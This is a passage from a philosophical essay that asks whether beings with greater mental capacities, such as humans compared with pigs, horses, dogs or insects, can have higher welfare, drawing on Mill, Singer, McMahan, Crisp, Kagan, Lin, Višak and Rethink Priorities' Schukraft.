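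Singer's most important concession is about hedonism. He says it doesn't seem true that a more intelligent being must have a greater capacity for happiness. Even if it were, we would have to consider that the greater capacity is less often filled. He wonders whether a preference utilitarian, who aims to satisfy preferences instead of maximising pleasure, could defend Mill's ranking more easily. That would depend on how to compare preferences held with different degrees of self-awareness, and he leaves the question open.

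Singer has since become a hedonist, and defended the view with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). His earlier doubt now matters more, because for a hedonist the human life is better than the horse's only if it feels better, and Singer had already denied that intelligence guarantees this. Višak finds that neither Mill's higher pleasures nor Singer's appeal to preferences about whole lives establishes the difference view, though she admits she has no conclusive argument against it.

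### Refusing to give up one's faculties

McMahan asks whether you would choose a fixed number of years of ordinary life or as many years as you like of the most contented life possible without normal psychological capacities. The second life would also lack everything that depends on those capacities, such as deep mutual understanding and difficult achievements. McMahan thinks that most of us would choose the ordinary life. He quotes Aristotle's remark that "no one would choose to live with the intellect of a child" for his whole life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. McMahan adds that although we may be nostalgic about childhood, nobody welcomes the "second childhood" of old age.

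McMahan's example has an advantage over Mill's pig, because every adult has had the mind of a child. But few of us remember much of our earliest years. McMahan has no survey showing how many people would refuse, although he is probably right that most would.

McMahan uses the refusal to support the claim that some people with very limited cognitive capacities could never be as well off as people with ordinary ones, even in the most favourable environment possible. He concedes that a narrow sort of hedonist could disagree. If someone with very limited cognitive capacities can feel as much physical pleasure as everyone else, an environment that supplied constant intense pleasure might make her life as good as any human life. The best lives of some animals would then be as good as ours too. This doesn't worry McMahan, because he believes that the arguments against hedonism are decisive. But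 before a hedonist gives up her theory, she will want to know why people refuse the exchange.

### Haydn and the oyster

McMahan's claim that we would refuse *any* number of contented years is strong. Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) tests a similar claim with a story. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel and be cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. You ask for Haydn. The angel, keen to get rid of the oyster's life, offers to make it as long as you like, while Haydn will still die at seventy-seven.

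If welfare is a single quantity that adds up over time, an oyster that lives long enough will have more of it than Haydn. Suppose each year of Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of welfare and each year of the oyster's contains 1. Haydn's 77 years total 77,000 units, so the oyster has more after 77,000 years. If the oyster's yearly welfare were lower but still above zero, it would still pass Haydn's total, only later.

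The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted in the 1920s that a very simple life could be better than a much richer one if it lasted long enough. Most people want to choose Haydn's life over an oyster's, however long the oyster lives, and they need to explain why adding up the value in each life over time gives the wrong answer.

Kraut (2024) replies to McTaggart that goods belong to different orders of value, an idea he finds in keeping with Plato and Aristotle. On this view, enough of the peculiarly human goods is better than any amount of the goods available to an oyster. Since this requires enough of the human goods, Kraut can hold that a whole life like Haydn's is better than a million years of the oyster's without having to say the same of one minute of Haydn's life.

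Another possibility is that each extra year of mild pleasure adds less than the year before. If the oyster's first year adds 1 unit and every later year adds 99.9% as much as the previous one, its total can never exceed 1,000 and so never overtakes Haydn's. But it is hard to see why the later years should be worth less to an oyster. They might be worth less to a person, because she would get bored, but an oyster can't. Readers who imagine floating in a bath for a thousand years are probably counting their own boredom.

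Saunders argues that Mill can answer Crisp without claiming that higher pleasures always outweigh lower ones, since quality and quantity can be traded off. But if extra quantity always makes up for lower quality at a fixed rate, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. For Haydn's life to be better however long the oyster lives, the rate would have to change as the oyster's life gets longer.

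Mill's wording is more modest than people sometimes notice. His judges refuse to give up a higher pleasure for any quantity of a lower one "which their nature is capable of". No human is capable of 77,000 years of warm baths, so we can't use his test, as he states it, to determine whether such a life would be worse than Haydn's.

Anyone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, also faces a problem. We can imagine a long series of lives from Haydn's down to the oyster's, each slightly duller than the one before but a hundred times as long. Each step looks like an improvement. If every step is, the oyster's life at the end is better than Haydn's. Rejecting that conclusion means accepting either that at some point a tiny loss of richness outweighs any gain in length, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Both are hard to believe, but many people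 find it even harder to choose the oyster's life.

Objective list theory can face this problem too. As *The Elements of Well-Being* explains, the theory allows that a life full of pleasure can still be of low quality if it lacks the other goods on the list. But pleasure is usually on the list, and if every year of it adds the same amount, the oyster's total will still overtake Haydn's. A list theorist who wants to choose Haydn therefore needs both a longer list of goods and a limit on how much pleasure alone can add to a life.

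Crisp's case is about whether length can make up for richness. Someone who chooses the oyster's life can still agree that Haydn is far better off at any given moment, and therefore that his welfare range has the higher maximum. She denies only that his life must be better overall.

### No one has been both a pig and a philosopher

Socrates knows only part of what a pig's life is like, though Mill says he knows both sides. He has eaten, slept and lain in the sun, so he knows something of the pleasures that pigs and people share. But he has never been a pig, and he doesn't know what it is like to find food by smell or to have no plans for next week.

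Nobody can report on having been both a pig and a person. A defender can reply that we often judge experiences we haven't had. For example, a doctor who has never broken her leg can reasonably believe that it hurts more than stubbing a toe. But she can rely on patients who have had both injuries.

In the nearest human cases, too, we hear mostly from people who now have the richer capacities. Adults can look back on childhood, but people with severe dementia usually can't compare their new life with the old one and tell us about it. The adults may be right, but we would also want to hear from people who have lost those capacities.

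### The judge's memory and tastes

Singer's third state is supposed to remove this difficulty, but whoever is in it needs enough self-awareness and rationality to compare two lives. Singer admits that in these respects it might be more like a human existence than a horse's. The worry is that the judge will miss conversation when she remembers being a horse, although the horse never missed it. (Whether human standards distort such comparisons more generally is a separate question.)

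The judge could still, in principle, prefer the horse's life, because being able to reason does not force her to prefer a life of reasoning. A sober person can remember that she had more fun when she was drunk, and an adult can believe that her best summer was when she was seven.

It is harder to say where her tastes come from. If she has only a human's tastes or only a horse's, she may favour the life that suits them. If she has no tastes at all, she has no basis for choosing. We could give her a mixture, but her choice could depend on the proportions, and deciding on those is the problem of weighting capacities again.

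*Why Not Noah's Ark?* doubts that Singer's question is helpful. It also mentions the objection that what matters is what actual animals desire, not what you would desire if you turned into one. Singer could answer that he is using the judge to find out how good the horse's life is for the horse, and that the judge remembers the horse's own desires. But no actual horse has a view about whether it would be better to be human. If only the desires of actual animals count, we can learn from them how well a horse's life is going for the horse, but we may not learn how it compares with ours. Some philosophers would also ask for whom the human life is supposed to be better.

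### Refusal may only show attachment

People refuse to exchange lives for reasons unrelated to how good the other life is. Suppose a contented nurse in Lisbon could swap lives with an equally contented carpenter in Osaka, taking on his memories, friends and character and losing her own. She would almost certainly refuse, and so would he. Each life can't be worse than the other, so their refusals don't show which is better. She loves her children and cares about her plans, and she may doubt that the person who woke up in Osaka would be her.

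A person who turned into a pig would lose at least as much. Mill says that few humans would agree to it, but their refusal may show only that they are attached to their own lives. Much of our dread of dementia may likewise be about losing people and projects we already love, which a pig hasn't lost.

Singer and Crisp can answer this objection better than Mill can. A soul in heaven has no children yet, and someone in the third state has been both creatures and is choosing a new life. If such choosers still preferred the human life, attachment could not easily explain it. But these choosers are imaginary, so we can learn from them only what we have put into the story. Real people can tell us what they would refuse to give up, but attachment may explain their answers.

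### Preference as evidence of value

Suppose all these problems were solved and every qualified judge preferred the human life. We could interpret their agreement in two ways.

The judges' preference might be what makes the human life better. Mill's remark that we must accept their verdict as final can be read this way. But then the value of a pig's life to the pig would depend on what other creatures think of it, and on who happened to vote. If 51 of 100 judges preferred the human life and two of them changed their minds, the pig's life would become the better one, although nothing had changed for any pig or human. A desire theorist can avoid this result by counting each creature's own desires, but then the judges' preferences no longer matter.

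It is more plausible that the judges' preference is evidence of which life is better. We trust an experienced wine taster because she can detect qualities the wine already has. Mill often writes this way too, as when he says that the judges' preference justifies us in ascribing a higher quality to a pleasure. But evidence can mislead, and we can ask what the judge has noticed. If she prefers the human life because it felt better, we need to know whether human pleasures are greater. If she prefers it because it contained friendship and understanding, she is assuming that these are good for whoever has them and that nothing in a horse's life makes up for their absence.

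## Whether more capacities give access to more of what is good

Some good things are available only to creatures with certain mental capacities. A dog can't follow a proof or confide in a friend. If understanding and friendship make a life better, then creatures capable of them can have better lives than creatures that aren't. A judge who prefers a human life because it contains friendship and understanding is relying on this argument, but we can make it without appealing to a judge.

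This is probably the best argument for the difference view. With its assumptions written out, it has four premises.

1. Deep friendship, achievement, knowledge and aesthetic appreciation are good for whoever has them.
2. Only creatures with advanced mental capacities can have these goods, or have much of them.
3. These creatures can also have the goods that simpler creatures have, such as play, food and rest.
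4. A life with more kinds of good in it can reach a higher level of welfare than a life with fewer.

It follows that the best lives open to creatures with advanced capacities are better than the best lives open to other creatures. The argument applies to any pair of creatures in which one can have every good the other can have, and more, so it doesn't require a complete ranking of minds.

### Kagan, Frey and McMahan

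Shelly Kagan gives a version of the argument in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks that people have "a vast array of goods" that animals either lack or have only in smaller amounts or less valuable forms. By "people" he means creatures with certain higher cognitive capacities, whatever their species, which may include great apes but excludes newborn babies. A dog may have a kind of friendship, for example, but without much mutual understanding. Kagan applies the same reasoning to comparisons among animals, and concludes that a dog is better off than a snake or a fish. He also cites with approval Philip Kitcher's remark, which Višak repeats, that "a fly's life doesn't amount to a lot, even at the best of times".

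Kagan concludes that people *generally are* better off than animals, but the argument is about how well their lives *could* go. His conclusion also requires that most people get a fair share of the higher goods, and that the evils that come with those goods, such as grief and humiliation, don't cancel the benefit.

Frey thinks a mouse's life is less good than ours because our extra capacities add "further dimensions to human existence". He presents this as what science seems to suggest at the moment. But scientists can at most discover by experiment which capacities a mouse has, not whether extra dimensions make a life better for the one who lives it.

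McMahan reports that when he asks students why people have a higher moral status than squirrels, they list mental capacities. With a little prodding, they also notice that many of the best things in human life depend on those capacities. Animals can enjoy playing, eating, mating, hunting and relaxing, but McMahan thinks they can't have any of the higher goods. He then makes a much stronger claim than the argument above supports. He says that however much enjoyment an animal's life contains, the animal's welfare is well below that of "even a barely contented human being", provided the human's life contains some of the goods that animals can't have.

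An example with invented numbers shows how much stronger this is. Suppose play, food and other simple goods can give a dog or a person up to 40 points of welfare, and the higher goods can give a person up to 60 more. The best human life is then worth 100 points and the best dog's life 40, as the argument implies. But Tom, who is barely contented, gets 10 points from simple goods and 15 from a lukewarm friendship and a passing interest in history. His total is 25, so a very happy dog is better off than he is.

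To put Tom above every dog, McMahan has to say that even a small share of the higher goods is worth more than all the enjoyment an animal could have. This is harder to believe than Kraut's view of Haydn and the oyster, which requires *enough* of the human goods. Perhaps McMahan is thinking of someone who has plenty of the higher goods but takes little pleasure in them, such as a distinguished scientist who has devoted friends but is in low spirits. His claim is more plausible about her, but only to readers who already think enjoyment is a small part of welfare.

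### The best-environment test

McMahan proposes a test for comparing the best lives that two beings could have. We imagine the most favourable conceivable environment for each being, feasible or not, without changing its nature or abilities, and compare the highest levels of welfare that the two could sustain. He uses the test for people whose cognitive capacities are comparable to those of some animals, but we can apply it to other pairs.

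The test distinguishes between disadvantages caused by a being's surroundings and those caused by its limited capacities. A man who uses a wheelchair is at a disadvantage in a building full of stairs, but ramps and lifts would remove that disadvantage. If dogs are worse off than people only because people have arranged the world to suit themselves, the gap should likewise disappear once a dog has a forest, a pack, unlimited rabbits and no fleas. If McMahan is right about the higher goods, a gap will remain, because even in those surroundings a dog can't understand another mind deeply or complete a difficult project.

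Irvin observes that we usually judge what an animal's life can offer in settings people have built for their own purposes, such as the small enclosures that keep veal calves from developing muscle. McMahan's test sets up the comparison fairly by removing these constraints, but it doesn't show whether the dog in the forest is as well off as a person in her own ideal surroundings. McMahan himself calls the test a heuristic device, and its result depends on whether the higher goods are basic parts of welfare, which a hedonist denies.

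Environments shape abilities, so it is also unclear what it means to leave a being's abilities as they are. Irvin imagines a community of chimpanzees whom people teach to use sign language and tools. After several generations, without genetic change, some of these chimpanzees might learn more effectively than any chimpanzee does now. If the ideal environment can include such teaching, a chimpanzee's best life could be better than we would guess from watching wild chimpanzees. Excluding teaching seems unfair, because most of the human abilities in the comparison also depend on it.

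### Whether a solitary animal lacks a good

Adult tigers live mostly alone. Suppose a tiger has a large territory, plenty of deer and no wish for company. Kagan's view seems to imply that its life is worse in one respect than the life of an animal with close companions. Faria reports that Višak questions this, arguing that we can't conclude that a creature has a lower capacity for welfare just because its life lacks some item on a list of goods, especially when philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list.

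Kagan could reply that lacking a good is different from missing it. The tiger isn't lonely, and nobody needs to feel sorry for it. McMahan agrees that virtually no one thinks an animal is unfortunate because it lacks the range of welfare that most people have. But a life can contain less good without being unfortunate. A man who has never heard music doesn't long for it, but we may still think his life would be better with it.

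The comparison with the man is limited, because he could come to love music, while company would just irritate the tiger. So we need to know why friendship is on the list. Višak holds that a theory of welfare should explain why good things are good for us, as well as identify them. A hedonist can say that friendship is good for people because they enjoy it. In Višak's outline of a list theory, by contrast, knowledge is good for someone simply because she has it. This gives us no way to settle whether friendship belongs on a tiger's list.

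If a list theorist explains the value of friendship by saying that it meets a deep need for company, then a tiger without that need lacks nothing. If the explanation is instead that a friend comes to know and appreciate another individual worth appreciating, the tiger does lack something, even if it doesn't care. According to Faria, Višak thinks that objective lists support her conclusion when they are not ad hoc. That seems right for a list based on needs. But a list based on the appreciation of valuable things isn't ad hoc either, and it supports Kagan's view.

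### Longer lists and higher totals

Even if friendship and knowledge count as goods for every creature, access to more kinds of goods may only provide more ways to reach the same total well-being. A café with forty dishes doesn't feed its customers better than one with four unless some of the extra dishes are better.

Many goods take time, so spending time on one leaves less for others. Suppose a dog spends ten hours a day on play, food and company, and each hour is worth 3 units of welfare to him, for a total of 30. His owner also has ten free hours, and she can spend some of them on novels and conversation. If each hour is worth 3 units to her too, whatever she does with it, her day is also worth 30. Her day is better than his only if some of her hours are worth more than 3 units, and having more activities to choose from doesn't show that they are.

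A list theorist has a good answer to this, which is that many of the goods on the list don't compete for time. A walk with an old friend provides exercise and friendship at once, and a person still has her friends and her knowledge while she eats lunch. So a creature capable of more kinds of good may be able to have more of them in the same hour. This is less plausible for pleasures, because one pleasure tends to distract us from another, so the fourth premise suits objective list theory better than it suits hedonism.

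Irvin describes two ways greater capacities might lead to greater satisfaction. On what she calls the discrimination model, a creature that can tell more things apart has more preferences. Someone who can't distinguish potatoes, parsnips, yams and turnips is happy with any of them. When she learns to taste the difference, she may come to prefer parsnips and enjoy potatoes less than she used to. She now has more preferences, but she may just have divided the same satisfaction among them.

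On the appreciation model, greater capacities give a creature access to new kinds of experience, such as love or reading Dostoevsky. Irvin thinks these probably add to the total, since a person who loves Dostoevsky enjoys a ripe mango as much as she did before. Kagan and McMahan need this model. It fits many of their examples, but new capacities can also make old goods harder to enjoy. A woman who can plan for next week can also worry about it, so she may never enjoy lying in the sun quite as her dog does. If so, the third premise isn't strictly true, although the new goods may more than make up for the loss.

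The result also depends on how we combine goods into one score. Višak describes a comparison by the animal welfare scientist Mark Bracke, who scored how well animals could meet each of their needs, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and averaged the scores. Dairy cows at pasture scored 3.19 and hens in battery cages scored 2.16. With an average, a creature with five needs and a creature with fifty have the same maximum score of 4. If we added the scores instead, the first could reach 20 and the second 200.

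Višak takes Bracke's method to imply the equality view. But averaging gives every creature the same maximum by design, so it is no evidence that they have the same capacity. The problem with adding is that the total depends on how finely we divide the goods. Dividing knowledge into history, mathematics and gossip gives a person three scores instead of one, though nothing in her life has changed.

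### Goods that humans lack

The third premise also assumes that simpler creatures have no goods of their own. A dog on a walk can smell which animals have passed by. If appreciating a landscape can be good for a person, perhaps exploring these smells is good for a dog in a way that no human can share. Each would then have goods that the other lacks, and we would have to weigh the dog's goods against the person's.

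A defender of the argument may say that enjoying smells is just one form of pleasure or perception, which people have too. But then we should describe human goods just as broadly, and a dog can have many of them in some form. Mathematics, for example, is one form of knowledge, and a dog also knows things, such as where its owner keeps the food. If we instead describe goods narrowly, each species may have some that the others lack.

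Kagan's remark about less valuable forms suggests a better reply. He can describe the goods broadly and say that understanding evolution is far more valuable than knowing where the biscuits are. Many people will agree, and Kagan denies that this is mere prejudice in favour of human lives. But the argument then depends on how much particular pieces of knowledge are worth to those who have them, which we can't find out by counting capacities. It could also rank our lives below those of some possible being, whose friendships and knowledge might be far more valuable than ours.

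### One theory of welfare or several

Kagan and McMahan apply the same list of goods to dogs and people. Invariabilism is the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare, and variabilism denies this. The philosopher Eden Lin argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that we should be invariabilists. Variabilism looks natural because beings with welfare differ so much, but Lin argues that these differences don't support it.

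In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin also argues that no sophisticated theory of welfare is true of newborn babies. He calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that things are good for you only when you relate to them in a way that takes a fairly advanced mind. On one such theory, something is good for you only if you value it, and valuing it involves believing that it is good. But newborns can be doing well without any beliefs about what is good. Defenders of such a theory can still say that it is true of adults.

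Lin asks us to imagine a newborn called Baby, whose life is full of pleasure and almost free of pain. Suppose hedonism is true of Baby now and the valuing theory is true of adults. At some point Baby becomes able to value things, so the valuing theory becomes true of him. Suppose he doesn't use this ability for a while, and his pleasures and pains stay the same. He values nothing, so according to the valuing theory nothing is good for him, and his welfare drops from very high to zero at best. Lin finds it incredible that merely gaining a capacity could lower Baby's welfare this much. He concludes that sophisticated theories aren't true of adults either.

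This argument doesn't refute the difference view. Lin points out that an objective list with pleasure on it isn't sophisticated in his sense, because a baby can do well through pleasure alone. The list can still include knowledge and friendship. As Baby grows up, those goods add to his welfare, and he loses nothing by becoming capable of them. Kagan and McMahan can accept all of this. Invariabilism helps them, because they want to say that a dog's life lacks goods found in a person's, which is easiest if the same list applies to both.

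If variabilism is true, their argument is harder to make. Suppose that the list for dogs contains only play, food, rest and company, and the list for people is much longer. A dog can then have everything on his list. He might still be worse off than a person who has everything on hers, because the goods on his list could add up to less well-being. To find out, we would need a way to compare the value of the goods on the two lists. Variabilism therefore removes the simplest reason for rejecting the equality view, but it doesn't establish that view.

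Bruckner (2021), in *Human and Animal Well‐Being*, defends different desire theories for animals and humans. A human benefits from satisfying a desire only if she can offer reasons for it, but an animal need not meet this condition. Digging a hole is therefore good for a dog who wants to dig one, but not for a woman who wants to and can offer no reason. Bruckner counts Lin's two arguments among the most important objections to his view.

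The second is difficult for Bruckner. Imagine a small child who loves digging and has just become able to give reasons, but hasn't yet given any. Digging was good for him yesterday, but today it no longer seems to be. Bruckner could say that the change from one theory to the other is gradual. But a child who was slow to start giving reasons would still become worse off, over months instead of overnight, even though his life felt the same to him.

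### More desires to satisfy

Desire theorists can argue for the difference view without a list of goods. In a passage that Irvin quotes, Singer writes that killing someone who has been hoping, planning and working for a goal deprives her of the fulfilment of those efforts. A creature that can't think of itself as having a future can't lose anything in this way. Tom Regan, who believes that humans and many animals have equal inherent value, also thinks that death harms a human more than a dog, because the human loses more opportunities for satisfaction.

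Singer and Regan describe what a creature loses by dying. To show that a planning creature can also have a better life while she is alive, a desire theorist has to argue that she has more desires than other creatures, including desires about her life as a whole, such as wanting to be a good mother or to leave the world a little better. On this view, the more desires she has, the more she can satisfy, so the more welfare is possible for her. Singer argues this way when he appeals to preferences about whole lives, an appeal Višak rejects.

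The obvious objection is that a creature with more desires also has more that can be frustrated. Suppose that each satisfied desire adds 1 to welfare and each frustrated one subtracts 1. A cow with ten desires, all satisfied, has a welfare of +10. A woman with a hundred desires has +40 if she satisfies seventy, but −10 if she satisfies forty-five. Refined desires may also be harder to satisfy. Irvin imagines someone whose taste in root vegetables develops until she wants parsnips with a light sprinkling of fresh coriander, which she will seldom get.

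This is a good reason to doubt that planning creatures are usually better off. But it doesn't affect how good their lives could be, because in her best possible life the woman satisfies all hundred desires and reaches +100. To deny that she has a greater capacity for welfare than the cow, we would have to measure welfare by the *share* of her desires that she satisfies. Višak seems to have this measure in mind when she says, in Faria's summary, that a satisfied pig can in principle be as well off as a satisfied human even if welfare consists in satisfying desires. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, concludes that most plausible theories of welfare suggest that animals differ in their capacity for welfare, by amounts that depend on the details of the theory and the facts about each animal.

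### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

If a life were better the more desires it satisfied, we could improve someone's life by giving her new desires and satisfying them. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives a well-known counterexample. Suppose someone makes you addicted to a drug that gives you no pleasure, and ensures that you always have a supply. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection. You would satisfy that desire every day for the rest of your life, but few people would think the addiction had made their lives better.

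In the 1990s, the philosopher Christoph Fehige argued from cases like this that a frustrated desire is bad for someone, but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire at all. He imagines giving Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then painting the tree red. In his view, Kate is no better off than if she had never had the desire.

If Fehige is right, the best possible life for any creature is one without frustrated desires. The cow and the woman then have the same maximum, but the woman's life can go worse. His view also implies that a long and wonderful life with one small disappointment is worse for the person than never having lived. Most people find this incredible. They could say instead that some new desires improve our lives and others don't. When a man becomes a father and wants to know his daughter well, satisfying that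 desire seems to improve his life in a way that painting the tree doesn't improve Kate's. But if this is because knowing one's daughter is more worth wanting, the explanation belongs to objective list theory.

Parfit suggested that a desire theorist could count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole. On this view, the injections don't benefit you because, all things considered, you would rather not be an addict. This fits Singer's emphasis on whole lives. But if only whole-life preferences count, and a dog has none, then nothing is good or bad for the dog, not even pain. Lin's argument about Baby would also apply, since a newborn has no preferences about his life as a whole. To avoid this conclusion about animals, a desire theorist could count simpler desires as well, adopt a separate theory for animals, or argue that animals have more reflective preferences than we tend to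 suppose.

### Whether animals have reflective preferences

Some recent writers defend this last option. They distinguish feeling an urge from judging that something is good or bad, and argue that many animals do both. An animal in pain represents its situation as bad, attends to it and tries to change it. A person who thinks "that hurts" may be doing little more than this, so it is unclear why her thought should count as a judgement if the animal's feeling doesn't.

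Experiments also suggest that pigs and rats can recognise what anxious states have in common, which might be a simple concept of one way of feeling bad. Carey and Fry (1995) trained pigs to press one lever repeatedly when a drug had made them anxious, and to alternate between two levers when they were not. The pigs then applied the rule to anxiety with other causes. Rats have learned similar tasks, and treat the feeling the drug produces like the feeling of meeting a predator or losing a fight. But people can use cues they are unaware of, so the animals may be telling the states apart without consciously judging anything.

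Preferences about a whole life are much more demanding. The philosopher Michael Plant doubts that dogs can have them, because judging how one's life is going overall requires choosing a standard and combining the parts of the life. One reply is that an animal might judge its whole life by the present moment alone. A man with severe amnesia might judge his life by how he feels right now, and we would probably still accept this as his view of how it is going.

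This reply stretches the idea of a whole-life preference a long way. The man with amnesia at least understands that he has had a life, but we have little reason to think a hen does. If her view of her life is just her current feeling, counting it as a whole-life preference ensures that her pain is bad for her. But she still has none of the long-term plans that Singer's argument depends on. There is better evidence of planning in apes and the crow family, so if plans make better lives possible, a crow may have more to gain from them than a hen.

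## Whether more capable minds feel more pleasure and more pain

According to hedonism, mental abilities make a life better or worse only by changing how it feels. So even if a crow has more plans than a hen, a hedonist will want to know whether the crow enjoys itself more.

Hedonists can still accept the difference view. Animals with stronger emotional capacities can have higher welfare, according to what Višak calls the "emotional capacities claim". The philosopher Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, thinks this claim follows naturally from hedonism. But the single-scale assumption also requires that creatures that think better feel more, which is much less obvious. A highly intelligent creature could have milder feelings than a simple one.

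### Intensity, duration, variety and rate

Jason Schukraft, in Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, takes the value of a valenced experience (one that feels good or bad) to be its intensity multiplied by its duration. On this view, a pain of intensity 6 that lasts ten minutes is as bad as a pain of intensity 3 that lasts twenty.

In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) starts from the five dimensions of consciousness that Birch, Schnell and Clayton proposed and asks which affect welfare. He thinks the intensity of feelings matters most, although it isn't explicitly on their list. For example, a numbing sadness can ruin a day without being complex.

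It is less clear how much variety matters. Suppose Carla can feel grief, guilt and embarrassment, while her dog can feel only grief. If grief is the worst of the three and is equally strong in both, the other two don't make Carla's worst moment worse unless she feels them along with grief. Dung thinks a creature that can have more good or bad experiences at once very likely has a greater capacity for welfare, but he leaves open whether it matters that those experiences differ in kind.

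Dung also imagines a being that spends its whole life carefully perceiving its surroundings but never feels good or bad. He is torn about whether its life could go well or badly, but he thinks perception alone would add very little. Sharp senses matter mainly because some feelings, such as the enjoyment of beauty, depend on them.

Creatures may also differ in how much they experience in a minute. If a bird's experience runs twice as fast as a person's, a minute of pain lasts twice as long for the bird. Researchers look for such differences by measuring the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the speed at which an animal stops seeing a flickering light as separate flashes. Dung gives figures of 60 flashes a second for humans, 87 for chickens and 145 for tsetse flies. If the rate of experience were proportional to these figures, a chicken would have about 45% more experience in a minute than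 a person, and a tsetse fly nearly two and a half times as much.

That assumption is very uncertain, because the test measures only how fast an animal's vision works. Schukraft estimates a chance of about 40% that it roughly tracks the rate of experience, even under ideal conditions. A faster rate might also go with weaker feelings. If pain exists partly to teach, an animal that experiences twice as much in a second could learn the same lesson from a pain half as strong. But if rates do differ, they don't follow the usual ranking of minds, which places humans above tsetse flies.

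Octopus arms can act with considerable independence, and Dung discusses the possibility that an octopus contains several streams of consciousness. If it does, he suggests that we might add their welfare together, which could give the whole animal a greater capacity for welfare than an animal with one stream. That total may be the right one to use when deciding how to treat octopuses. But it doesn't show that any one subject in the octopus has a better life, just as having ten fairly happy people in a house doesn't make any of them very happy.

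### How thinking can deepen or dull a feeling

People often assume that greater understanding makes feelings deeper. A woman who looks forward to her sister's visit for a month enjoys the anticipation as well as the visit, and when her sister dies, she grieves over the years they would have had together. Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl, whom Schukraft quotes, argue that humans may be able to suffer more than mice or rattlesnakes because we remember past suffering and anticipate future suffering.

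But memory and anticipation can also make pain easier to bear. A man with toothache can take comfort in knowing that he will see a dentist on Thursday and that his teeth didn't hurt last week. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argues that an animal without a sense of time can't take such comfort, so a similar pain might be worse for it. She speculates that creatures with only a rudimentary sense of time may be worst off, because they can dread pain but can't reason themselves out of the dread. If she is right, suffering doesn't steadily rise or fall as a sense of time develops.

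Schukraft finds the same mixed effects in other abilities. A person who understands why she is having an injection feels only the pain of the needle, while a dog at the vet may also feel alarm and betrayal. But someone who can judge that a pain is unjust may suffer more from it. Self-awareness may allow a creature to fear death, but it may also help the creature distance itself from what it feels. The ability to direct attention probably reduces pain. Bjekić and colleagues (2018) found that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli are less sensitive to pain in the laboratory.

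A simpler mind may also need more intense feelings in order to learn. If pain teaches an animal what to avoid, a slow learner might need stronger pain. Schukraft calls this entirely speculative, because slow learners might benefit more from consistent lessons than from painful ones.

He is more confident that emotional complexity widens the range of feelings. Graham, Higuera and Lora found in 2011 that people with severe depression lost about 80% of their well-being on average, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain. A creature that can't become depressed may therefore escape one of the worst states there is. Many of the best human experiences involve love, so a creature that can't love may miss them. But many animals seem to have a good deal of emotional complexity, which isn't the same as cleverness. Mothers and infants bond in virtually all mammals, and dogs that receive shocks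 they can't escape eventually stop trying to avoid them, even when escape later becomes possible.

These mechanisms mostly concern how much a particular injury or pleasure affects a creature, and we may not be able to infer from that how strong its feelings could get. Thinking about Thursday's appointment helps with toothache, but probably does little for someone in the worst pain she could ever feel. Schukraft separates the range of feelings that are *possible* for a creature from the range that is *characteristic* of its species. In one of his examples, pigs and chickens could both in principle have feelings as low as −100 or as high as +100, but pigs' feelings commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens' only from −10 to +10. A pig's ordinary life would then contain far more joy and misery than a chicken's.

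Most of this evidence is also about suffering. There is much less about joy, which matters more for how good a life could be.

### What feelings evolved to do

Višak gives hedonists an evolutionary argument for the equality view. Pleasure evolved to guide a creature's choices among the options it has. Fresh food has to feel better to a mouse than rotten food, but opera doesn't have to feel better than cheese, because no mouse has to choose between them. Human feelings guide choices among human options in the same way. If a mouse's best options have to attract it as strongly as a person's best options attract a person, we should expect the two to have similar ranges of feeling, however different their options are.

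A person has many more options than a mouse, but choosing among them may not require stronger feelings. Adding marks to a thermometer lets it show smaller differences in temperature without widening its range. Similarly, a person may need finer distinctions between pleasures than a mouse does, but the best of those pleasures may feel no better than the mouse's best.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers stronger pleasures from a longer list of activities, but it is a weaker argument for equal ranges. Suppose a mouse's three options feel like 1, 2 and 3 to the mouse, and a person's feel like 10, 20 and 30 to the person. Both will choose the third option. If feelings only have to rank options, evolution could have given the two creatures very different ranges, and their choices would look just as sensible.

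The activist Matt Ball has suggested that an insect's strongest sensation would be only "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft replies that such faint feelings would be poor motivators. One could object that weak feelings are enough for an insect, because they compete only with other weak feelings. Schukraft answers that intensity and motivation normally go together. We would find it strange if someone in agony had no urge to escape, or if someone would do anything to avoid a mild itch. So anyone who thinks insects act vigorously on very faint feelings should explain how their motivation came to be so much stronger than their feelings.

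He also doubts that an experience could take up all of a tiny brain and feel like the worst thing in the world. Extreme pain is distracting, and an animal constantly overwhelmed by its feelings would make bad decisions. These arguments count against the idea that some animals have only faint feelings or only extreme ones, but animals could still differ greatly in how intensely they feel. The arguments also apply only to creatures that evolved, and an engineered mind might have a much wider range of intensity.

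Other evolutionary arguments suggest that ranges do differ, though not in line with intelligence. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals may have evolved to feel less pain, or only to hide it better. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal argue that humans, and perhaps other highly social animals, evolved to feel more pain in some situations because visible distress brings help. Animals that die young have less time to benefit from painful lessons, so they may have less need for fine-grained pain. A larva may likewise feel less than the adult it becomes.

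Evidence from brains favours the view that humans have a similar range of pleasure and pain to other animals, at least among mammals. Many of the brain regions that researchers connect with human pleasure and pain have counterparts in other mammals, with much the same chemistry. Schukraft concludes that we have more reason to think our range is roughly the same as other mammals' than to think it is much wider. He is far less sure about birds, fish and insects, which scientists have studied less.

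### Why the same signs may go with different feelings

Measuring feelings directly would be better than guessing at them from evolution. Animal welfare scientists use signs such as heart rate, stress hormones and behaviour, which work fairly well for finding out whether an animal prefers one kind of bedding to another. But these signs don't show how one animal's feelings compare with another's.

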